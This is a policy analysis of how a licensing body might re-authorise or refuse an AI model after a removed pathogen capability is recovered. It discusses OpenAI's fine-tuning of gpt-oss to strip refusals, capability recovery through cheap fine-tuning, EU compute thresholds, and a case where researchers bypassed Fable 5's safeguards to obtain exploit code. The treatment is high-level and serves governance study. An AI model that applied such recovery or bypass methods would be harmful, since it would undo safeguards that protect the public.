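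In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run further tests, in which the altered gpt-oss scored on average about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 and about the same as o3. Wallace and colleagues also looked at the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests.

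Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. The extra training in biology contributed less. The study is therefore more informative about refusals and tools than about recovering a capability that a developer has removed.

In cybersecurity, the additional training achieved very little. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

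The comparison with o3 served a different purpose from the others, because nobody could download o3. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had also judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. An altered gpt-oss that was no better than o3 would therefore probably be below that level too.

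Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what was already available, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not given the other open-weight models the same extra training, so those models could probably do more than the results show, which would make the added risk smaller. However, they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and they note that restoring the filtered documents might have improved gpt-oss further. The comparison covers only models available in August 2025.

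Judging a release only by the risk it adds also has a more basic limitation, because a series of small increases in capability could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. If each new model were 5% more capable than the best one already available, capability would double after about 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute risk of a release as well as the risk it adds. For Larch, that would mean setting a level of danger that no open-weight release may exceed, whatever other developers have already published.

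### Knowledge and practical ability

These estimates all depend on what level of capability counts as a recovery. Most recovery studies use a WMDP score, which covers only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological misuse may also require a model to interpret images and use other software.

OpenAI's study came closer to testing practical ability. In one test, the altered gpt-oss wrote long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat and beat the experts' score of about 20%. In other tests, it had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it remained below the experts even after additional training on that skill.

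For one of these tests, experts with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used in a laboratory and that nobody could find online. They introduced an error into a step and described what would go wrong. The questions depended on practical details that scientists often learn by doing, such as how to prepare a tissue sample. Wallace and colleagues kept 52 of the procedures and asked 12 other experts to answer questions about them. Even this was a written test, and nobody used the model's advice in a laboratory.

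The laboratory's $40,000 is therefore an upper limit only on the cost of recovering the level of capability it tested. If Larch regained its quiz score but still couldn't work out why an experiment had failed, the cost of making it useful to an inexperienced attacker would remain unknown. That cost could be far higher than $40,000, or lower if the attacker already knows the facts and needs only practical help that the removal didn't affect.

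## When a changed model needs a new decision

A licensing body can't reconsider Larch every time someone changes it or publishes a new test, so it has to decide in advance which events call for re-authorisation. Possible triggers are the amount of computing power used to change the model, a measured change in what it can do, a change in its intended use, and new evidence about an unchanged model. The table shows whether each trigger would lead to a review in the three cases where Larch regains its pathogen capability.

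| Trigger | A laboratory recovers the capability in its own copy | The hospital-software firm restores some of it by accident | An anonymous group restores it in the published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on the change | No | No | No |
| Measured change in capability | No, because the authorised Larch is the same as before | Yes, if someone tests the firm's version | Yes, if someone tests the group's version |
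| Change of intended use | No | Only if the authorisation didn't cover hospitals | Yes, but the group won't declare it |
| New evidence about an unchanged model | Yes | Yes, if the firm or developer notices | Yes, but too late to recall the weights |

Compute fails as a test in all three cases, yet the EU uses it to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on legal duties for the result.

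### The one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act accepts that other companies may modify a model into a new one, but leaves open when they become providers themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an answer. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is roughly its potential for large-scale harm. As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original:

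$$C_{\text{change}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}, \qquad C \approx 6PD$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The Commission offers the approximation on the right for large language models of a common type.

Training a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about $6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning it on, say, 10 million tokens takes about $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, 500,000 times less than the threshold. A modifier would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Even fine-tuning on the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on filtered models would take about 17,000 times fewer operations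 than the threshold.

Recovering a capability by altering a model's internal representations does not update its weights. For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to weight updates, so it would count none of the compute used for this kind of recovery.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. To include fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from one third to less than 1/1,500,000, and almost everyone who fine-tunes a model would then become a provider.

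The one-third rule makes more sense for its original purpose, which is mainly to determine who must document a modification, follow copyright law and summarise the new training data. A company can usually check it without testing the model. The European Commission reasonably expects a model modified with enough compute to meet the rule to have changed significantly, but a model modified with less may also have changed significantly. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

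A modifier who doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold. For most general-purpose models, this is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. In the example, that is a seventh of the ordinary threshold, but still about 70,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning. For models with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of $10^{25}$ operations.

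The one-third criterion is only "indicative", the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. A recovered pathogen capability could therefore count as a significant change in capability however little compute it took. However, the Commission lists exceptions to its compute criterion for what counts as a general-purpose model, but none to the one-third criterion. A hospital-software firm that read the guidelines would reasonably conclude that its fine-tuning didn't make it a provider.

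No revision of the rule is known. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since published answers to common questions. According to CADE, these say that responsibility may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system.

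The European Commission suggests that whoever controls a model's weights may count as the one who modified it. If the hospital firm fine-tunes Larch through the developer's online service, that is probably the developer. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, however much compute it takes, so retraining would not make Larch a new model. The developer of a model with systemic risk must still keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

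### Testing what changed

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) summarises earlier research on ways of improving a finished model. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The research covered ordinary improvements rather than the recovery of removed capabilities, but it still shows that compute is a poor substitute for measuring what a modified model can do.

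To use capability as a trigger, a licensing body would record how the authorised version of Larch scored on hazard tests and compare the scores of every significant new version with that record. It would have to decide how large a rise matters. On a test with 1,273 questions, the length of the WMDP biology test, two equally capable models that score around 30% could easily differ by two or three points by chance. A rise of five points would be hard to explain by chance.

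The developer should always compare an update with the authorised version. If it compared each update only with the previous one, ten updates that each added three points could take Larch from 30% to 60% without a review.

A changed model can also keep the same quiz score while its removed knowledge becomes easier to recover. For instance, an update might weaken whatever suppresses the pathogen knowledge without releasing it. The licensing body would therefore need to repeat the quiz and at least a small recovery test after any update that alters the weights.

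This testing costs money, and most fine-tuning is harmless. In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose a hybrid test for substantial modifications, which combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases a risk. How well this test covers recovered capabilities depends on how a regulator combines the two parts. If a change must meet both, the compute threshold excludes the hospital firm's fine-tuning before anyone considers the risk. If either is enough, the regulator can review a dangerous change that used little compute, but only if someone notices the danger.

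Williams and colleagues suggest narrowing who must do the testing. A downstream modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had either significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, and the use of a lot of compute. Anyone who met these conditions would have to register with the authority and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken effective measures against it.

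The anonymous group clearly meets these conditions, because it restored the capability on purpose. The hospital firm probably doesn't, because it didn't know it had altered the safeguard. The developer could change that by stating in its supply terms for Larch that ordinary fine-tuning may restore a hazardous capability. The firm would then have a reason to suspect a problem and would be responsible for checking.

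In an earlier version of the article, Williams and colleagues add that modifiers could be exempt if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. Evidence that a capability was successfully removed might justify such an exemption. If the laboratory then recovered the capability with few resources, the exemption would no longer be justified, and everyone who had already modified Larch would need to check their own versions.

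### A new use for the same model

A model can need a new decision because someone wants to use it for a new purpose. The AI Act has stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, and the intended purpose of a system is whatever its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Mayer Brown describes draft Commission guidance from May 2026 that treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding them. Companies further along the supply chain can also take on the provider's duties, for example by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one.

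These duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, after a postponement that took effect in July 2026. Mayer Brown adds that the Act will cover high-risk systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly, although the position for public authorities is less clear. The laboratory's discovery that someone could restore a capability in Larch would not change its design.

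A change of use is a good reason to review the hospital firm's product if Larch's authorisation covers only research laboratories. Hospital staff would use it differently, and its mistakes could harm patients. But the recovered pathogen capability is unrelated to the firm's intended use, which is still to write better reports. The anonymous group does have a new use in mind but is very unlikely to disclose it, so a licensing body that relied on stated purposes would mostly review people who state them honestly.

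### New evidence about an unchanged model

The laboratory's recovery of the capability changes what the licensing body knows about Larch, but not Larch itself. The EU has a rule for a similar situation. It presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations have systemic risk, but a provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially, or when it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

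Larch's licensing body could adopt almost the same wording, which would cover the laboratory's finding even if the developer had been entirely honest.

The EU rule itself is unlikely to apply to Larch. It covers only decisions to exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules, and the Commission doesn't accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption. Larch's developer would have to argue that capability removal makes the model less capable rather than just reducing its risk. This argument would be much harder to defend if the capability were recovered with few resources.

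*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a scoring rule that would let new evidence change the decision on an unchanged system. The regulator scores the system from 0 to 100 on five aspects, such as how reliably people can control it, and gives each score an uncertainty range. In safety-critical settings, the bottom of each range must be above the pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark for control is 70, and Larch passes with a score of 80 and a range of 74 to 86. After the laboratory's finding, the regulator changes the score to 78, with a range of 62 to 94. The best estimate is still above 70, but Larch now fails because the regulator is much less certain and the range extends below 70. This seems right for a hazardous capability, where a confident mistake could do serious harm. Producing the score is hard because there is no agreed way to convert a $40,000 recovery into points.

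The proposal also makes certificates expire, so a regulator would eventually revisit a model even if nobody reported anything. Each certificate covers a particular deployment, which includes the model, the people who oversee it, the means of shutting it down and the place where it operates. That works for a hospital that runs Larch, but published weights have no single deployment to certify, and anyone who downloads them can choose not to apply for a certificate.

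A licensing body also needs a way to set aside recoveries that don't matter, since a determined laboratory can almost always recover a removed capability with enough training. A sensible rule is to require a new decision when a recovery costs less than the authorisation assumed. If the licensing body approved Larch on the basis that recovery would cost $400,000, a recovery for $40,000 calls for a new decision. One that costs $600,000 can simply be recorded, unless it uses a new method that other people could make much cheaper.

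This trigger works only if the authorisation records how difficult recovery was assumed to be, and for whom. Otherwise the developer can say after any recovery that it had expected this.

### Changes to medicines and aircraft

Other regulators have dealt with modified products for decades. Williams and colleagues describe how regulators in the EU and UK sort changes to an approved medicine by risk. A manufacturer only has to notify the regulator of a minor change, such as a small adjustment to the production process, but needs approval before making a change that could affect the medicine's safety, quality or effectiveness. Makers of generic versions must show that their product is equivalent to the original.

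Aviation works similarly. In the US and EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for instance by adding new wing tips to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. The company has to test how the new part affects the whole aircraft, because a wing tip that is safe by itself may put too much load on the wing. If the redesign is extensive enough, regulators treat it as a new aircraft.

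Williams and colleagues conclude that if AI models needed approval before release, major modifications might need new approval, while minor ones could go ahead with little or no oversight. The comparison with aircraft is useful for the hospital firm's case. The firm's fine-tuning data may be completely harmless, but the licensing body would need to know how fine-tuning on it changes Larch.

Sorting changes into minor and major is harder for AI models than for aircraft. An engineer can usually predict that a new seat cover won't affect the engines, but nobody can predict the effects of fine-tuning as confidently, because a short run on harmless text can restore most of a suppressed capability. A licensing body would therefore have to test a modification before calling it minor, at least until developers can show that some kinds of fine-tuning never restore the capability in their model.

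Aircraft are also large, expensive and easy to identify, so an airline that flies an uncertified one will probably be caught. A modified copy of Larch would be harder to detect because it would fit on a portable drive.

### Who can be made to comply

Williams and colleagues compare three ways of handling risky modifications. A government could regulate downstream modifiers directly, make original developers responsible for reducing the risk, or make no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. They recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in any regulation of original developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if harm continued despite these measures.

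One reason for caution is that there is surprisingly little proven harm from modified models, although Williams and colleagues point out that harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. Many modifiers are also small companies that could not afford a long approval process, and some of them understand the original model too poorly to judge how they have changed it.

The more serious objection to licensing modified open weights is that nobody could enforce it. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on the Hugging Face platform, many of which appear to be modified versions of others. A regulator checking a hundred a day would need almost 25 years to get through them, and people would keep uploading new ones. A group that has deliberately restored a pathogen capability may be anonymous, abroad or both, and it has no reason to apply for a licence even if honest modifiers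 do.

This objection is persuasive about anonymous groups but much less so about the hospital firm, which has an address, a product and customers who could demand proof of approval before they buy. A licensing requirement could work reasonably well for companies that sell modified models even if it did nothing about people who give them away.

For everyone else, the licensing body has to do its work before the developer first publishes the weights, while the developer is identifiable and still wants something from it. Williams and colleagues argue that original developers should have to account for likely modifications in their risk assessments, but that many other duties a government might give developers, such as monitoring what modifiers do, would be impractical for open models.

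Larch should therefore have had two authorisations instead of one. The licensing body could have approved the online service straight away and required a separate decision shortly before the weights went public. It would then have considered the laboratory's finding, which arrived eight months before publication, as part of that second decision. Under the single authorisation, it has to reopen its original decision to consider the finding.

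Review before release can cover only the attacks known at the time. The licensing body can allow for later discoveries by requiring a wide margin between the tested recovery cost and the lowest cost it would accept, but it can't remove the risk.

Williams and colleagues warn that original developers might respond to strict duties by banning modifications altogether, which would strengthen the largest companies and prevent a lot of useful work. For example, fine-tuned versions of Larch might be safer or more accurate in hospitals than the original.

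### Who must report a recovery

All the triggers except compute depend on someone telling the licensing body about the change. No known EU rule specifically requires anyone to report a recovery, though some existing duties are similar. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which the European Commission takes to include serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model's weights. Any other incident counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed in the AI Act, such as a death or serious damage to property.

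The developer may have to report a theft of Larch's weights even if the thief never uses them. Yet if the developer publishes the weights and someone restores the pathogen capability, it may have nothing to report until somebody gets hurt.

Even these duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Training the illustrative model with 8 billion weights took about one-fourteenth of the $10^{25}$ operations at which the EU presumes such a risk. Unless the Commission individually designated the model as having systemic risk, its provider would have no duty to report serious incidents, however much information about pathogens the model contained.

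The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the documents that providers send to the AI Office, including a Model Report under a voluntary code of practice. A recovered capability that contradicts the safety claims in such a report would be an obvious reason to revise it, but a developer that hasn't signed the code has no such report.

A licensing body could fill most of these gaps through the conditions of Larch's authorisation. The developer should have to report a recovery like the laboratory's within a few days of learning about it. The laboratory should also be able to report the recovery directly to the licensing body, since the developer has an obvious interest in delay. The confidentiality agreement might now forbid that, so the authorisation should require the developer to allow such reports in every agreement it signs with testers.

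The hospital firm can't report a recovery it hasn't noticed, so its duty has to begin with a test of the fine-tuned model. The developer or an approved laboratory could run the test so that the firm never handles hazardous questions. If the test finds the capability, the firm should tell the developer and the licensing body. The developer should then warn its other customers, because their harmless data might have the same effect. If the firm fine-tuned Larch through the online service, the developer holds the modified weights and should do the testing and reporting.

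The anonymous group will not report anything, and it may not fall under the EU's rules for providers, which cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The developer is the best substitute, and its authorisation could require it to look for altered copies of Larch and report any that have regained the capability. Model-sharing sites may find such copies sooner, but Williams and colleagues leave open whether these sites need their own regulation.

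A duty to report recovered capabilities works badly if a firm expects to lose its product after an honest report, because the firm may then choose not to look very hard for them. The licensing body could reduce this problem by being more lenient when a firm promptly reports an accidental recovery than when it hides one.

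## Refusing re-authorisation

Once the licensing body knows that someone has recovered Larch's pathogen capability, it can refuse to approve the model again. The refusal can cover every use, open release only, certain users or a single version. Its effect depends mostly on whether the weights are already public.

### What a refusal can cover

| What the licensing body refuses | While Larch is only a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
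|---|---|---|
| All use | The developer switches the service off for everyone | Law-abiding companies stop offering Larch, but downloaded copies keep working |
| Open release | The weights stay private and customers keep the service | The developer can only stop further downloads from its own site |
| Some users | The developer blocks them, if it can tell who they are | Anyone with a copy can carry on |
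| One version | The developer moves customers to another version | Law-abiding companies drop that version, and others can keep it |

Refusing open release fits the laboratory's finding best. The weights aren't due out for another eight months, and customers can't repeat the laboratory's work through a service without fine-tuning. Biologists could therefore keep using Larch at fairly low risk.

The licensing body could refuse only the hospital-software firm's version and take no action against the original. But harmless data may have restored the capability in other customers' versions too, so the body might also refuse every fine-tuned version until someone has tested it.

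Refusing re-authorisation is too late to stop the anonymous group, which already has its copy. It could still influence the next model, because a developer that expects to lose its approval over a weak removal has a good reason to test the removal properly before applying for approval.

### The case for refusing

The developer won approval by claiming that nobody could cheaply restore the pathogen capability. If the application put the cost at $400,000 and a laboratory restores the capability for $40,000, the claim was wrong. The licensing body would presumably turn down a new developer who applied today with the same evidence. Leaving Larch's approval in place would favour Larch only because it applied before anyone ran the test.

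The developer can reply that the approval also relied on filters, monitoring and identity checks, none of which failed. That is a good argument for re-authorising the online service, but not for open release, where those safeguards no longer apply.

A false claim doesn't prove that Larch is dangerous. The laboratory may have restored Larch's quiz score without restoring any practical skill, or used expertise that few attackers have. If the developer bears the burden of proof, Larch loses its approval until the developer resolves these questions, but if the licensing body bears it, Larch stays available until that body shows that the danger is real.

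There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which holds the weights and training records, can pay for tests, and profits from approval. Anderljung and colleagues propose a licence that lasts only as long as the developer can show that it meets the safety standards.

The developer's best reply is that it can't prove the capability is unrecoverable. No number of failed attacks can establish the minimum effort that recovery would take, so requiring proof that a removal will last would amount to refusing permanently. The licensing body should therefore ask for evidence the developer can produce, such as failed attempts by several independent teams that used different kinds of attack and stated budgets.

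How much evidence it should ask for depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that someone could cheaply turn Larch to pathogen work, $H$ the extra harm to expect if so, and $B$ the benefit that people would lose through a refusal. Refusing does more good than harm when $pH > B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{H}$$

If $H$ is ten times $B$, the licensing body should refuse whenever $p$ is above 10%, so the developer has to make the body at least 90% confident that recovery is expensive. Larch adds less harm if other models already offer the same capability. If that lowers $H$ to 1.25 times $B$, the body should refuse only when $p$ is above 80%, which in effect moves the burden of proof to the licensing body.

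Nobody can measure $H$ or $B$ accurately for a biological weapon, but the formula still shows why each kind of refusal needs its own decision. Refusing only open release deprives users of less than switching off the service does, so $B$ is smaller and weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No regulator is known to have refused re-authorisation because someone recovered a removed capability. The closest case is from June 2026, when the US government used export controls against two models from Anthropic, an American AI company. That case concerned a reported way to bypass a model's safeguards, not the recovery of a removed capability.

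Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, particularly against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Fable 5's weights therefore still contained its dangerous abilities, and preventing their misuse depended on the safeguards.

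Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

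The order formally covered only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that the government intended the full shutdown. It cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

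According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided its evidence only verbally. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had carried out a review and that the law did not require one.

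The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the order: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a power to stop goods from reaching foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

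The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, soon sued, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. No ruling in the case is known.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored that model for a set of US organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

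In a letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These included telling the government about malicious activity and working with it on protocols for future models. The result was much like a conditional re-authorisation, although nobody called it that.

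It is hard to tell how much the order improved safety. Anthropic says that the government's testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had found inadequate. But this is the company's account, and no detailed technical account from the government is known.

The remedy would also have been useless for open weights, because Anthropic added a filter outside the model and left the underlying abilities in place.

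### The case against refusing

Refusing re-authorisation adds little safety if people can get the same capability elsewhere, because an attacker will take whichever route is easiest. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5. In its tests, many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them.

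A regulator can reply that these tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. Other models' success at those tasks doesn't show that they could do everything else Fable 5 might do once someone bypassed its safeguards. For Larch, the developer would have to show that another model offers the whole pathogen capability at a similar cost, and the licensing body would have to check again whenever that model changed or became unavailable.

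Lawful users also lose access. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. Some problems for users continued after the suspension ended, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems.

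The usual answer is to refuse as little as possible. The exemption for trusted partners restored some defenders' access to Mythos 5 within two weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Larch's licensing body could likewise avoid cutting off vaccine researchers by refusing only open release. If it had to stop the online service, it could exempt identified laboratories or give customers time to finish their work, unless an attack seemed close.

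Anthropic's other objection was that the government acted on a single narrow finding. Every safeguard in the industry has some weakness, it argued, so recalling models on this basis would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic proposes to score each bypass on four questions instead:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
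- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain the technique

A licensing body could adapt these questions to recovered capabilities. The laboratory's method would probably score high for breadth, because recovery methods tend to restore a whole subject at once. Dang and colleagues found that a correction for biology also worked for cybersecurity. The objection about narrow findings is therefore weaker for a typical recovery than it was for Fable 5. The laboratory's method would score lower for effort, since it took specialists and $40,000, and lower still for ease of discovery until somebody published it.

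Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, all of which have an interest in how governments judge models, so a licensing body should set its own pass marks even if it uses their questions.

The licensing body also can't always wait for a broader demonstration, because attackers may produce one before researchers do. The standard of evidence should depend on whether the body could correct a mistake. A narrow finding could justify postponing the publication of Larch's weights, because publication can't be undone. Switching off a working service that the developer could repair should require stronger evidence.

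### The unpublished US framework

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out licensing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

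In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of that promise. The two can probably coexist legally, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the executive order authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department relied on export law, so the disclaimer did not protect Anthropic.

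OpenAI's experience supports Conner's wider point. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July, according to an Axios report that Conner cites, the administration cleared OpenAI to launch it broadly. No law had required OpenAI to ask, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The administration finalised the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not disclose its contents. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. No later publication is known, so outsiders can't check whether the framework has a rule for recovered capabilities.

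Larch might not qualify for it in any case. The executive order tells the National Security Agency to use a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities to choose which models are covered. A biology assistant that could help someone make a pathogen might do badly on that test.

In September, six technology companies signed a separate White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor might notice that a removal had failed, but the accord is voluntary and gives no authority the power to withdraw a model.

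### Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act

The EU doesn't approve general-purpose models before release either, but it has a published power to take them off the market. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

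The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU. The article doesn't repeat this condition for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, which would be difficult without a similar evaluation.

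The laboratory's finding could start this process even though Larch hasn't changed. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a concrete risk, and the Commission can then get access to the model and test it. However, the Commission can investigate on this ground only if Larch counts as a model with systemic risk, and a small specialist model may not.

The Commission can also begin with a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, for instance by delaying the release of the weights, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This would probably be the best outcome for Larch. The Fable 5 case ended in a similar way, but here the service could keep running during the talks.

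For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which gets back or disables what users already have. Larch's developer could withdraw public weights by taking down the download page, but it could not recall copies already downloaded, even if the Commission asked it to. The Commission's powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and there is no known withdrawal under Article 93.

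### What a fair procedure needs

US constitutional law sets different requirements for a refusal depending on whether a court treats it as taking away something valuable or as restricting speech.

The first comes from the guarantee of due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed the private interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Larch's developer could lose a business, and the risk of error is considerable because a recovery result can depend on a few badly chosen questions. Both factors favour showing the developer the evidence and hearing its answer before deciding. The weights are eight months from release, so there is time to do this.

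In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), where city officials wanted to destroy poultry they considered rotten. An imminent release of dangerous weights might justify the same approach, but the hearing would have to follow quickly.

If publishing weights counts as speech, the requirements for a refusal are stricter. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that such a board must decide within a short, fixed period, that a court must review any ban promptly, and that the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof. Supporters of AI licensing want the developer to bear that burden instead.

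It is unsettled whether this applies to model weights. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and found that export licensing of such code lacked the safeguards in *Freedman*. The court later withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the panel never decided it. Weights also resemble speech less than source code does, because nobody can read them. And in a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses, the leading opinion dropped the requirement that the government go to court, partly because the licensing officials weren't judging what anyone said. A licensing body that refuses Larch because of a tested capability could make a similar argument, but it would be wise to gather enough evidence to win even if it had the burden of proof.

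The export controls fell well short of these standards. Anthropic received no detailed reasons and had no hearing before the order took effect. Congress has also exempted decisions under the export control statute from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so challengers are mostly limited to claiming that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote to overturn the restrictions.

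Providers have clearer rights under the AI Act. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent.

Publishing all the evidence would be dangerous if it explained how to restore a pathogen capability. Larch's licensing body could publish the result, the cost and its reasons, and show the method in confidence to the developer and any court that reviews the decision.

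### Objections to licensing itself

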